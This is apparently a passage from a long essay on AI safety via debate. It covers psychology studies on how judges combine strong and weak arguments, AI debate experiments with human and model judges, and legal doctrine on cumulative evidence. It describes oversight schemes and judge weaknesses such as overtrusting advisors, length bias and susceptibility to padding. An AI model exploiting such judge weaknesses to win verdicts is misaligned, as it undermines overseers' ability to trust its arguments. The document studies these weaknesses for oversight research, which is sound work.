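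The lower bound assumes that human judgment is a *black box*, meaning that a protocol can learn what a judge thinks only by asking. In other areas of computer science, stronger methods become possible when the checker can inspect how a computation works. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls this implausible for people, since it would mean reading the code behind a person's judgment. Another possibility is to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, since the protocol requires only that he understand the structure of her argument. There seems to be no published response to the paper yet.

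The proofs also assume that the judge answers the last question correctly. In a robust case, a lie has to be spread over many sub-claims, so Bob can easily pick a false one. But if the lie consists of thirty small exaggerations, the judge may still be unable to tell that the one Bob picks is exaggerated.

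## How human and machine judges weigh one strong point against many weak ones

Most of the calculations so far assume a judge who adds up the evidence correctly, like the ideal judge in feature debate. Psychologists have spent decades testing how people combine strong and weak information, mainly in studies of persuasion, products and first impressions. They have found that people depart from addition in several ways, some of which favor a case with one strong point and others a case with many weak ones.

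### Adding and averaging

Suppose a judge rates how convincing each argument about the poet's letter is from 0 to 10, and gives the railway argument a 9 and a typical detail about the poet's habits a 2. Mentioning the detail alongside the railway raises the case from 9 to 11 if the judge adds the ratings, but lowers it to 5.5 if the judge averages them, even though the detail is true and relevant.

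Simple averaging can't be quite right, because it would make two strong arguments no better than one. A common version of the theory therefore includes the judge's starting impression in the average. If that impression is 0 and counts as much as one argument, the two rules give these results:

| Case | Adding | Averaging with a starting impression |
|---|---|---|
| The railway | 9 | 4.5 |
| The railway and one detail | 11 | 3.7 |
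| Two arguments as good as the railway | 18 | 6 |
| One detail | 2 | 1 |
| Forty details | 80 | 1.95 |

Under this kind of averaging, a new argument helps only if it rates higher than the judge's current impression. Forty details raise that impression more than one does, but no number of them can raise it above 2. A judge who averaged would therefore prefer the railway to any number of details.

*The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) reports seven studies in which people tended to rate a strong offer lower when it included a minor extra. In one example, they thought a scholarship of $1,750 plus $15 for books was less generous than $1,750 alone. The paradox is that people who put such offers together expect the extra item to help.

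Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" Reasons*, tested whether adding weaker reasons makes an argument less persuasive. They compared real lists of ten reasons with shorter lists of the strongest reasons from each. Among 34 smokers, those who read the two strongest reasons to quit rated their inclination to quit at 5.36 out of 7, against 3.90 for those who read all ten. Among 107 students, the intention to vote was 6.25 after three reasons and 5.54 after ten. The largest study asked 223 people whether an advertisement convinced them that others should consider a particular university. One version gave a single reason, and the other gave ten, ending with the claim that students would never run out of coffee houses. The average rating was 4.48 for one reason and 4.01 for ten.

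These results are weaker than they look. The difference was about 0.8 standard deviations among the 34 smokers, 0.4 among the 107 students and 0.3 among the 223 online readers, shrinking as the samples grew. The p-values for the main results all lie between about 0.01 and 0.05, which is a reason to replicate them. Averaging also doesn't fully explain the smoking result. When people rated the reasons one at a time, the eight weaker ones scored 5.79 for seriousness. Smokers who saw all ten together rated the consequences of smoking at only 4.80, which is lower than any average of the separate ratings should be.

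The readers may also have sensibly inferred that a university advertising its coffee houses had probably run out of better things to mention, while one that gave a single excellent reason had others. The students who compared reports on television programs for Glazer and Rubinstein seemed to reason similarly about what a speaker had left out.

### Two cases side by side

Debate differs from these studies because the judge compares two cases, which may lead the judge to add up the strength of each side's points instead of averaging it. In *The Adding-and-Averaging Effect in Bundles of Information*, Weaver and Garcia report four studies in which people averaged when they judged one package of information alone and added when they compared two. For example, a job at a little-known credit union might weaken a résumé that also lists Goldman Sachs when an employer reads it alone, but strengthen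 it when the employer compares it with another résumé.

Krüger and colleagues (2014), in *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited*, found something similar in three experiments with products. People liked a product with an extra item more when they could compare it directly with the same product without the extra. Being able to compare may explain part of the original paradox. In the university study, the people choosing an advertisement saw both options, and 83% of them preferred the ten reasons, while the people judging it saw only one version.

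However, two debaters' cases are less alike than two versions of one product, where an extra item stands out because everything else is the same. If one debater talks about a railway and the other about spelling, it is less obvious that the second has nineteen more points. Weaver and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may add up arguments they meet on separate pages or after a delay, so the turns of a debate might help the debater with more points.

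If judges do average, agents trained on thousands of verdicts will learn to leave out weak but true points, even without the one-flaw rule. Human presenters often miss that weak points lower the average. When Weaver and colleagues asked 34 people to choose an anti-smoking campaign, 88% chose the longer list.

### Irrelevant facts and strong ones

Irrelevant information can also weaken a strong point. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named this the *dilution effect* in 1981. People in their studies predicted a student's grades confidently when they knew he studied 3 or 31 hours a week, but more moderately when they also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants he kept.

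Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the experiment with 160 undergraduates. Some expected to explain their impressions in an interview afterwards, while others believed their answers were confidential. The table shows how far their predictions were from the average grade, in grade points:

| What they learned about the student | Answers confidential | Expected to explain |
|---|---|---|
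| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Also irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Also relevant facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Also relevant facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

When students expected to have to explain their judgments, irrelevant facts weakened the case almost as much as real opposing evidence did. These students tried hard to use every fact, and one decided that the short relationships of the student being judged were a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. A second scenario, about whether a patient was likely to be a child abuser, produced similar results.

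In feature debate, a human judge, unlike an ideal one, might find the point about the railway less convincing after hearing about the envelope. If so, Alice would do better to stay silent in her spare turns. Bob might also weaken the railway point, without refuting it, by surrounding it with harmless facts about the letter.

Relevant facts that pointed the same way did not dilute the prediction, which is more encouraging for a cumulative case. The increase from 0.58 to 0.67 was not statistically significant, but students who expected to explain themselves responded significantly more to relevant evidence, whichever way it pointed. Asking a judge to justify the verdict might lead the judge to give Bob's details more weight, but it would also make the judge more vulnerable to padding.

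Psychologists disagree about why dilution happens. One explanation is that listeners assume a speaker wouldn't mention something irrelevant. *The Conversational Basis for the Dilution Effect* (2005) reports that, in an experiment with product information, the effect disappeared once the experimenters gave people reason to doubt this assumption. The effect had persisted when Tetlock and Boettger told their students that the information might not be useful, so a general warning may not be enough. A debate judge might need to hear that this particular debater gains by filling time.

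Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that irrelevant facts change how well a person fits a category. Keeping plants makes someone seem less like a typical lazy student, but another irrelevant fact could make him seem more like one and strengthen predictions based on that category. On this view, padding a case with irrelevant facts could help a debater if those facts fit the debater's story.

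Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, question whether people combine evidence wrongly. They used simple visual stimuli and asked for likelihood ratios, so they could compare each answer with the correct one. People judged strong and weak evidence together accurately but overrated the strong evidence when it appeared alone. If the same is true of arguments, judges will overrate a strong point made alone, and adding weak ones will make their estimate reasonable.

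This would also limit the otherwise attractive remedy of having a judge rate each argument separately and a computer add the ratings. Adding the ratings would avoid averaging, but the total would still include an inflated rating for the railway. The remedy would favor Alice if judges overrate strong items, and Bob if they slightly overrate each of his forty details.

### When people count arguments

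People who don't think carefully about a message may make the opposite mistake and favor the longer case. Petty and Cacioppo tested this in 1984 by asking students to read arguments for a new university examination. According to Weaver and colleagues, some students read three strong arguments and others read nine specious ones, one of which compared requiring the examination only for graduate students to racial discrimination.

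Students who thought the examination might start the next year found three strong arguments more persuasive than nine bad ones, while those who thought it was ten years away found the nine bad ones more persuasive. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, attribute such results to the rule of thumb that longer messages are more likely to be right. A reader who follows this rule has little reason to notice how good the arguments are.

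The study of reasons to exercise fits this explanation. The 54 students in its focal sample also completed a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking. Those who enjoyed it more than average were less likely to plan to exercise after ten reasons (a score of 3.66) than after three (4.99). Those who enjoyed it less leaned slightly the other way, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

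The direction of the bias may depend on how much effort a judge makes. A tired judge might reward twenty worthless points, which is the abuse that the one-flaw rule is supposed to prevent. A more attentive judge might penalize Bob for including his weakest details. Correcting for either bias without knowing which one the judges have would be a mistake.

### The advantage of a vivid argument

The railway argument is vivid as well as strong, and its vividness could make it more persuasive. Psychologists usually test this by presenting the same message in two ways, for example with a personal story instead of statistics, or a photograph instead of a diagram. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all".

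Blondé and Girandola's *Revealing the Elusive Effects of Vividness* (2016) combined 43 experiments, with 7,575 participants in total, and found that vividness had a modest effect. Vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones, and intentions by 0.39. The difference in attitudes means that a random person who saw the vivid version would have a more favorable attitude than a random person who saw the plain version about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

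The true effect may be smaller. The analysis left out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, and including them would probably have lowered the estimate. When a study had several levels of vividness, Blondé and Girandola compared only the highest and lowest. They also mention two experiments in which people thought a vivid message was more persuasive, but it did not change their own attitudes more than a less vivid one did. This may be one reason people worry so much about striking arguments.

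Vividness can also distract. Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, propose that it helps when the vivid part of a message fits its theme and hurts when it doesn't. The meta-analysis found no significant difference of this kind across studies, but the effect of vividness did vary with how much people remembered and how much they thought about the message. In one experiment that Blondé and Girandola cite, vivid information had an effect only after a delay. A judge who decides as soon as the debate ends might therefore be less swayed by vividness than one who decides the next morning.

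A vivid presentation probably helps a little, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it would often outweigh a much stronger case. In most of these experiments, nobody replied to the vivid message, whereas Bob can point out that a striking fact proves little.

### What judges have done in actual debates

Researchers usually test debate against *consultancy*, in which a single AI advisor argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research. The judges, who could read only verified quotations from the stories, were more accurate with two debaters than with one advisor.

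Khan and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar result with language models as debaters, and their human judges were up to 88% accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024), using weaker language models as judges, also tested debate on science and general knowledge questions that did not come with a text, and found that it did not help on those.

The stories came from a type of test that is less suitable for cumulative cases than it looks. A question can take a long time to answer and still have a short proof, because the judge may need only the two sentences that a debater has found. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes one such test, QuALITY, whose writers designed most questions to require a full understanding of the passage. For each difficult question, fewer than half of the people who skimmed the passage for 45 seconds answered correctly.

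*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real disputes by using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views of the pandemic, and the other half were skeptics. Two copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, debated over three rounds with citations, and the judge could ask questions.

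Across 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, while across 448 consultancies, in which a single advisor argued for one answer, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage was about 15 percentage points for judges with mainstream views, but for skeptics it was less than 5 points and not statistically significant. Judges who started with the right answer and then heard an advisor argue for the wrong one ended up right only 49% of the time.

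Rahman and colleagues also had two language models classify the debaters' tactics. Both models found conflicting evidence in about 67% of the debates, but they agreed that a debater had attacked an inconsistency or fallacy in only 7% or 8%. Stories and emotional appeals were rare. These debaters mostly answered evidence with more evidence. The experiment shows that debate can help on contested questions, but it barely tested single-point refutation or vivid arguments.

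The claims also had definite answers, and a debater could sometimes support a claim with a single good study. Questions about values are different because people disagree about which considerations matter. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* doubts that debate can settle what a person ought to want, because nobody knows how to provide the right answers for training and different people would need to hear different arguments.

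### Language models as judges

Language models will do much of the judging in training, because people are too slow and expensive. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites 2023 research which found that model judges favor answers based on their position or length, and also favor answers they wrote themselves. Current models may behave differently, but all three biases are easy to test for.

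A judge who prefers longer arguments could favor a cumulative case, but could also reward padding. A word limit removes much of this advantage. Running each debate in both orders shows whether the judge favors whoever speaks first or last. Neither precaution shows whether the judge adds or averages the strengths of the points within a case.

Model judges can also be too trusting. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model that judged consultancies for Khan and colleagues believed the advisor about 90% of the time, although the advisor was wrong in half the cases. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether the debater with the right answer was the more skillful one. Training the judge reduced this dependence but did not remove it.

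Results about people may not apply to model judges. GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of the debates about COVID-19, almost exactly as often as the human judges, but it agreed with them only 67.9% of the time. They would have agreed about 58% of the time even if their mistakes had been unrelated. So the model and the people mostly made their mistakes in different debates, and a model could easily avoid dilution but have some other bias. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of the human judges to imitate, its accuracy rose to as high as 78.5%, but it agreed with the human judges themselves no more often than before.

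Human and machine judges also make mistakes about single points, and a case with many points gives them more chances to do so. Zhang and colleagues study a procedure in which a person checks one part of a claim at a time, accepts the claim after enough successful checks, and rejects it at the first failure. Each added check makes the person more likely to catch a lie, but also more likely to reject a true claim by mistake. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of true points, the judge will accept all twenty of Bob's details only about 54% of the time, even if he made no errors. Under the one-flaw rule, a cumulative case could therefore fail because of the judge's mistakes as well as the debater's.

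Splitting up the work doesn't necessarily make the judging more reliable. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each person judged only one step of an argument. The group caught some invalid arguments, but people disagreed widely about individual steps and their combined verdict was unreliable. A point may be hard to judge without its context, and so may many details in a cumulative case.

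### An experiment that would separate the effects

None of these experiments compares one strong point with many weak ones while holding the total evidence fixed. The persuasion studies change the total whenever they add a reason. The debate studies don't measure how the evidence is distributed, or how much a model judge's confidence falls when an opponent refutes one of several independent points.

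An experiment could test this with debates over whether invented letters are genuine or forged. A computer would set how often each trait appears in genuine letters and in forgeries, and these rates would fix the strength of each fact. The better-supported side's evidence would always total 4, and the other side's would total 2. In half the debates, the better-supported side would have one fact worth 4 and its opponent ten facts worth 0.2 each. In the other half, the better-supported side would have twenty facts worth 0.2 each and its opponent one fact worth 2.

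A judge who heard everything and added correctly would give the better-supported side an 88% chance of being right in both halves. With a limit on the number of facts, even an ideal judge of the kind in feature debate would treat the two halves differently. The table assumes that debaters may pass when they run out:

| Facts allowed per side | Ideal judge's confidence in the better-supported side if it has one strong fact | If it has twenty weak facts |
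|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 14% |
| 5 | 95% | 27% |
| 10 | 88% | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | 88% |

Varying the limit on how many facts debaters can present would separate the effect of a short debate from the judge's bias. If people gave the better-supported side 27% when it could present only five of its twenty facts, the limit would be responsible. If they still gave it 50% after hearing all twenty, they would be underweighting small considerations. Other versions could let debaters fill spare turns with irrelevant facts, or describe the same fact plainly to some judges and vividly to others.

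A separate test is needed for how judges respond to refutation. Suppose one side has twenty weak facts, and one of them is refuted after the judge has heard everything. The judge's confidence in that side should fall from 88% to 86%. If it falls to 50%, the judge is treating the case as a chain, in which every fact is needed, without being told to. If the better-supported side instead has a single strong fact and that fact is refuted, confidence should fall from 88% to 12%. A judge who stays near 88% is too slow to give up a striking argument.

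The experiment should also include debates in which both sides have a total of 3, one from a single fact and the other from fifteen. An ideal judge who heard everything would choose each side half the time, so any consistent preference would be a bias. About 200 debates with different judges, fewer than the 448 in the COVID-19 study, would usually be enough to detect a 60% preference for one kind of case. Detecting a 55% preference would require nearly 800.

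The hardest choice is what to tell the judges about the strength of each fact. If they see exact frequencies, a language model can just multiply them, and the experiment will show little about how judges weigh ordinary arguments. If they don't, a bad verdict could mean that they misjudged individual facts or that they combined them badly. A separate group of judges could rate each fact alone, which would show how much of the error comes from misjudging individual facts.

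The debate format in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* could be used to test how judges weigh one strong point against many weak ones, since its pool of evidence is already fixed. The experimenters would only have to write stories in which one suspect has a single damning clue against him and the other has twenty slightly suspicious habits.

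## Item-by-item attack in courtrooms and other human disputes

People argued about cumulative cases long before anyone proposed debates between AI systems. Someone offers many weak reasons for a conclusion, and an opponent shows one by one that each is inadequate. Philosophers of religion have disagreed about whether this is a fair reply, and courts and competitive debaters have had to make rules about it.

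### Ten leaky buckets

In *God and Philosophy* (1966), the British philosopher Antony Flew discussed a common defense of the traditional arguments for God's existence, which admitted that none of them was a proof but held that they might still carry weight together. Flew compared this to expecting ten leaky buckets to hold water when one won't. He argued that a failed proof is not evidence of anything, and that collecting several doesn't help.

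He was right if each argument is worthless. Suppose an argument works only by using a word in two different senses. People could make that mistake whether or not God exists, so the argument has a likelihood ratio of 1. Ten such arguments have a combined ratio of 1^10, which is still 1. But an argument can fail as a proof and still be weak evidence, and ten independent arguments with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 have a combined ratio of about 13.8:

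| Listener's starting probability | After ten worthless arguments | After ten weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 61% |
| 1% | 1% | 12% |

Two people can therefore agree about the strength of all ten arguments and still disagree about the conclusion, because they started in different places.

Richard Swinburne, a philosopher who defends belief in God, replied to Flew in *The Existence of God* (1979). He pointed out that several arguments can together make a conclusion more likely than not even if each raises its probability only a little. Blood on a man's hands doesn't make it probable that he committed a particular murder, and neither does a motive or his presence nearby, but all of these together might. Swinburne also thought Flew's image of ten leaky buckets was badly chosen, because the buckets will hold water if they are pressed together so that the solid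 parts of one cover the holes in the next.

Combining arguments does not fix a weakness they all share. Suppose ten arguments all assume that the universe must have an explanation, and a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that this assumption is false. If it is false, the arguments are worthless, and a listener who began 50% confident in the conclusion stays there. If it is true, the arguments might bring the listener close to certainty. The listener's overall confidence therefore can't exceed 75%, however many such arguments there are.

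Basil Mitchell defended cumulative cases in *The Justification of Religious Belief* (1973) without using probabilities. He imagined two explorers who find a shallow hole. One thinks it looks odd, and the other thinks it is ordinary. They find smaller holes nearby and later, in a cave, fragments of a plan for a building. The first explorer concludes that the holes once held the building's posts. The second can still explain each hole separately, and objects that the plan doesn't account for all the holes.

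Mitchell thought that historians and literary critics often face such disagreements and have to settle them by judgment, because no formal rule will. His example also shows how this can go wrong, since the first explorer decides how to arrange the fragments and may arrange them to fit the holes.

### The electrician and the four studies

American courts face this problem when an expert witness relies on many studies. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal trial judges have had to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. They can check each study or the conclusion the expert draws from all of them.

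The US Supreme Court considered an example in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner was an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, who often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid that cooled the city's transformers. Some of the fluid contained polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which Congress had mostly banned as a health hazard. Doctors diagnosed him with lung cancer in 1991. He had smoked for about eight years, and he claimed that the PCBs had promoted the cancer, not that they alone had caused it.

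His experts relied on animal studies and four studies of people. The trial judge went through them one at a time and found something wrong with each:

- In the animal studies, researchers had injected massive doses of PCBs into infant mice, which developed a different type of cancer.
- An Italian factory that exposed its workers to PCBs had more lung cancer deaths than expected, but the researchers saw no grounds for blaming the exposure.
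- A Monsanto factory that made PCBs also had somewhat more deaths than expected, but the increase was not statistically significant.
- Norwegian cable workers had a significant increase, but that study concerned a type of mineral oil and did not mention PCBs.
- A group in Japan with PCB exposure had a significant increase too, but these people had also swallowed toxic rice oil.

The judge excluded the experts' testimony, and Joiner lost without a trial. The Supreme Court held that the judge had acted within her discretion. It said she could find the studies insufficient "whether individually or in combination", but it gave reasons only for rejecting them individually.

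Justice John Paul Stevens dissented on this point in a separate opinion. He agreed that each study was unpersuasive alone, but the experts had never said otherwise. They had relied on all the studies together, along with Joiner's medical records and interviews with him. Stevens thought that an expert could reasonably combine the Italian and Monsanto studies with other data and infer that PCBs promote lung cancer. He noted that the Environmental Protection Agency and the defendants' own experts weighed evidence in the same way. He also doubted that the Supreme Court had seen enough to decide. The experts had cited at least thirteen researchers, but the trial judge discussed only six of their studies, and the record contained only one.

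Stevens's argument is stronger for some of the studies than for others. Two studies can each fall short of statistical significance but reach it together. Suppose that in each of two independent studies, chance alone would produce an increase in deaths at least as large as the one observed 10% of the time. A standard method of combining the results lowers this figure to about 3.5%. The Italian and Monsanto studies could support each other in this way, unless they had the same flaw. If workers at both factories smoked more than other people, for example, studying a third factory with many heavy smokers would add nothing. The study of mineral oil may be one of Flew's buckets, since its result might be equally likely whether or not PCBs promote cancer.

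### Five lines of evidence about benzene

The approach that Stevens defended succeeded in the First Circuit's *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products Group, Inc* (2011). The First Circuit is the federal appeals court for most of New England. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, blamed benzene for his acute promyelocytic leukemia (APL), a disease that develops in only about two to four people per million each year. His expert, the toxicologist Martyn Smith, estimated that a statistically significant result would require hundreds of thousands of highly exposed workers and an equal number of unexposed people. He relied instead on five lines of evidence:

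1. Benzene causes acute myeloid leukemia, the wider group of diseases that includes APL.
2. All the diseases in this group probably begin with genetic damage to the same kind of stem cell.
3. The body turns benzene into substances that damage the chromosomes of stem cells in bone marrow.
4. Some of these substances also inhibit an enzyme that keeps chromosomes intact, and chemotherapy drugs that inhibit this enzyme can cause APL.
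5. A few studies reported more APL than expected among workers exposed to benzene, though the increase was not statistically significant.

After a four-day hearing, the trial judge found problems with the evidence and excluded Smith's testimony. The First Circuit reversed, saying that the judge had treated the lines of evidence "atomistically", as if each had to support Smith's conclusion alone. Smith had claimed only that they supported it together.

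His five lines are not all independent, however. The first matters for APL mainly if the second is true. The fourth may also have a gap, because drugs inhibit the enzyme in different ways and may cause different leukemias. His case therefore consisted of several separate arguments, some with steps that depended on each other. If APL turned out to have a different origin from the other diseases in the group, the evidence about the enzyme and the workers would remain.

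Item-by-item screening can reject such a case even when the combined evidence is strong. Suppose five independent lines of evidence each have a likelihood ratio of 3. Each alone would take a judge from even odds to 75%. A judge who wanted 90% from every line would reject all five, although together they give odds of 243 to 1. But if the expert has exaggerated and each line has a ratio of only 1.5, the combined odds are 7.6 to 1, and lower still if the lines share a weakness. A jury that hears a famous scientist describe five lines of evidence may be unable to tell these situations apart.

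This is the main argument for screening. Weak science is easy to accumulate, and an expert who wants to reach a conclusion can usually find a few studies that lean that way. There is also no formula for combining them. The First Circuit accepted that the last step in Smith's method is professional judgment and that reasonable scientists may reach different conclusions. Schachtman Law's *WOE-fully Inadequate Methodology*, a blog post, calls the method an *ipse dixit*, a conclusion that rests only on the expert's word. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends the decision, argues instead that courts should not second-guess conclusions that depend on substantial scientific judgment.

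### What changed in 2023

In *Milward*, the court ruled that an expert may combine lines of evidence that are insufficient alone. It ruled separately that if the facts behind an expert's opinion are weak, the jury should usually decide how much that matters.

An amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702, in force since December 2023, makes the ruling about weak facts harder to defend. Under the text reproduced by the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the side offering an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the expert's methods are reliable, and the expert applied them reliably to the case. According to the drafting committee's notes, quoted in the law firm Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*, many courts had wrongly left such questions to the jury. Lasker, Shimada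 and Proctor (2024), who write from the defense side, read the notes as an explicit rebuke to courts that had resisted stricter screening.

But the amendment does not require judges to screen studies one by one. It concerns whether the testimony has a sufficient basis, which can consist of many studies. A judge could apparently follow the new rule and still weigh Smith's five lines of evidence together, as long as the judge, not the jury, decided whether they were enough for a reliable opinion.

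The new wording also applies to experts who offer one striking piece of evidence. Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, a first-person account of the drafting, reports that the scientist Eric Lander asked for standards to ensure that forensic testimony was valid and not overstated. Carlton Fields explains that an expert's opinion must now stay within what the evidence and methods can support. A forensic examiner who calls a match certain when the method can show only that it is probable would break this rule, even if every study the examiner cited were sound.

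### Ten reasons to stop a minivan

Courts weigh many small facts in criminal cases too. In January 1998, Border Patrol agent Clinton Stoddard stopped a minivan on a dirt road in Arizona and found more than 100 pounds of marijuana. The driver, Ralph Arvizu, argued that the stop was illegal. An officer may stop a car briefly on "reasonable suspicion", which takes less evidence than an arrest does. The trial judge found that ten facts, taken together, justified the stop.

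On appeal, the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Ralph Arvizu* (2000) examined the ten facts separately. It gave seven of them little or no weight and decided that the other three were not enough. The table combines its reasons with the account of those three in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Arvizu* (2001), the government's brief to the Supreme Court:

| Fact | What the Ninth Circuit did with it |
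|---|---|
| Smugglers used the road to avoid a checkpoint | Counted it, but as only moderately significant because many people used the road innocently |
| Arvizu drove by within an hour of the agents' shift change | Counted it, but gave it little weight because the shift change was still about 45 minutes away |
| Smugglers often used minivans | Counted it, but noted that minivans were popular family cars |
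| Agents had found drugs in another minivan on the road a month earlier | Discounted it, because one case doesn't make all minivans suspicious |
| The minivan slowed down near the agent | Discounted it as a normal reaction to seeing the police |
| Arvizu sat stiffly and didn't acknowledge the agent | Discounted it as ordinary behavior |
| The agent didn't recognize the minivan as local | Discounted it, because visitors also used the area |
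| The children's knees were raised, as if their feet were on something | Discounted it, because they might have been resting on a cooler or a picnic basket |
| The children waved for several minutes without facing the agent | Discounted it, because children often behave oddly |
| The owner's address was in a neighborhood known for smuggling | Discounted it, because where people live is irrelevant |

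In *United States v. Ralph Arvizu* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Ninth Circuit's decision. It rejected the lower court's "divide-and-conquer analysis" and said that courts must consider all the circumstances together. Slowing down may be normal for a driver on a busy San Francisco highway, but it can be more suspicious on a remote dirt road that smugglers use.

Suppose 2% of vehicles on that road carry drugs and each of the ten facts has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Together, the facts raise the probability to about 54%. The three facts the Ninth Circuit counted raise it to only about 6%. The court gave no weight to the other seven, which have a combined likelihood ratio of about 17.

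These numbers hold only if the facts are independent, and some of them clearly aren't. A driver who is nervous around police may slow down, sit stiffly and look straight ahead, whether or not he is carrying drugs. If slowing down and looking stiff are really one fact, the probability falls from 54% to 44%. The cases that reach court are also a biased sample, because defendants challenge a stop only when the police have found something, and by then the officer knows that the suspicion was correct. A family that really was on its way to a picnic would probably never have challenged the stop in court.

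The Ninth Circuit noticed another weakness in the agent's reasoning, which treated both the driver's failure to wave and the children's waving as suspicious. If failing to wave makes smuggling more likely, waving must make it less likely. Both could be suspicious only if the children's waving wasn't normal, and the trial judge, who had watched the agent demonstrate it, described it as "mechanical".

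Some of the Ninth Circuit's reasons had little to do with the strength of the evidence. It wanted the law to be predictable, since nobody can know whether a new combination of facts will justify a stop until a court has ruled on it. It also worried that counting a person's address would weaken the rights of people who can't afford to live elsewhere. A court could agree that an address is evidence of smuggling and still exclude it to protect those rights. The Supreme Court responded to the concern about predictability by saying that reasonable suspicion can't be reduced to neat rules.

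Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote the Court's opinions in both *Joiner* and *Arvizu*, although they seem to conflict. Both opinions restored the trial judge's decision, but one judge had decided what a jury could hear and the other whether an officer could briefly stop a car. The difference in treatment is still striking, because an officer may combine ten facts that each have an innocent explanation, while a judge may reject an expert's combined opinion after discussing the studies only one at a time.

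### Looking at each item without throwing it away

The ban on divide-and-conquer analysis is still in force. The Ninth Circuit (2026) now applies it to its own cases, and the Supreme Court used it again in April in *District of Columbia v. R.W* (2026). In that case, a police officer responded to a radio call about a suspicious vehicle at about two in the morning. As he arrived, two people ran from a car, and the driver began to reverse with a rear door still open. A local appeals court excluded the radio call and the runners from its analysis, then found that the late hour and the moving car did not justify a stop. The Supreme Court reversed, saying that the lower court had ignored the most revealing part of the encounter.

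Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that any readable opinion has to go through the facts in turn, weigh some more heavily than others, and then assess the total. The majority had done this too, and had also left out facts it thought insignificant, such as the make of the car. In her view, the lower court chose a poor word when it said it had "excised" some facts, but its method was not wrong.

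She is right that facts can be examined separately, since somebody has to decide how much each one is worth before anyone can add them up. The mistake is to round small weights down to zero. Suppose a judge ignores every item with a likelihood ratio below 2. The judge would count a single argument with a ratio of 58 but ignore ten arguments with a ratio of 1.5 each, which are equally strong together. Such a judge could assess every item accurately and still be badly wrong about the case.

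Whether an item is evidence at all is a separate question from whether it is sufficient. A judge can reasonably discard the mineral oil study if it has no bearing on PCBs, and a debate judge can do the same with a detail about the poet that turns out to be false. But only the whole case needs to be sufficient. When weighing the whole case, the judge has to consider whether the items share a source or a flaw, which reviewing them one by one is unlikely to reveal.

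### When silence counts as agreement

Competitive debaters have a different problem because their rules require them to answer so many arguments. In American policy debate, where two teams of students argue about a proposed government policy, judges usually treat an unanswered argument as conceded. They accept it as true for the rest of the debate, even if they doubt it, so that the result depends on the debaters' arguments rather than the judges' opinions.

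This convention makes weak arguments valuable. If an argument takes ten seconds to state and thirty seconds to answer, a debater who makes twelve such arguments in two minutes gives the other team six minutes of work. The pressure is greatest in the middle of a high school debate, when one speaker has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of speeches by the opposing team. A speaker with a 5% chance of overlooking each of twenty arguments has a 64% chance of missing at least one.

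Debaters therefore learned to talk faster. Many practice "spreading", a blend of "speed" and "reading". The fastest exceed 300 words a minute, about twice the speed of conversation, and untrained listeners can hardly follow them.

This style suits a cumulative case less well than it might seem, because the final speeches usually narrow to one or two arguments. Little time is left by then, and a team does better to explain one argument fully than to mention ten. It can often drop the others without hurting its case by accepting the opponent's reply that they are false or unimportant. But it can't simply drop an argument that the opponent has shown to support the opposing side. The early arguments are mostly separate attempts to win, and a team presents many to find out which one the opponent answers worst.

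Each argument therefore has to be able to win the debate alone, which encourages exaggeration. Policy debaters are known for arguing that a modest proposal would lead, step by step, to nuclear war. Such a chain of events is usually very unlikely, but if the opponent doesn't answer the argument, the harm of nuclear war can outweigh a dozen realistic benefits.

The 2018 design by Irving and colleagues drops the requirement to answer every point, so debaters have no reason to speak quickly or overwhelm the opponent with weak ones. Presenting a long list is risky because one mistake can lose the debate.

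A policy debater, by contrast, loses very little when an opponent refutes an argument. But both systems end with a single argument, and neither has the judge add up what remains. Bob's details about the letter would do badly in either. In policy debate, Alice could concede that the poet misspelled a word and still deny that this proved much.

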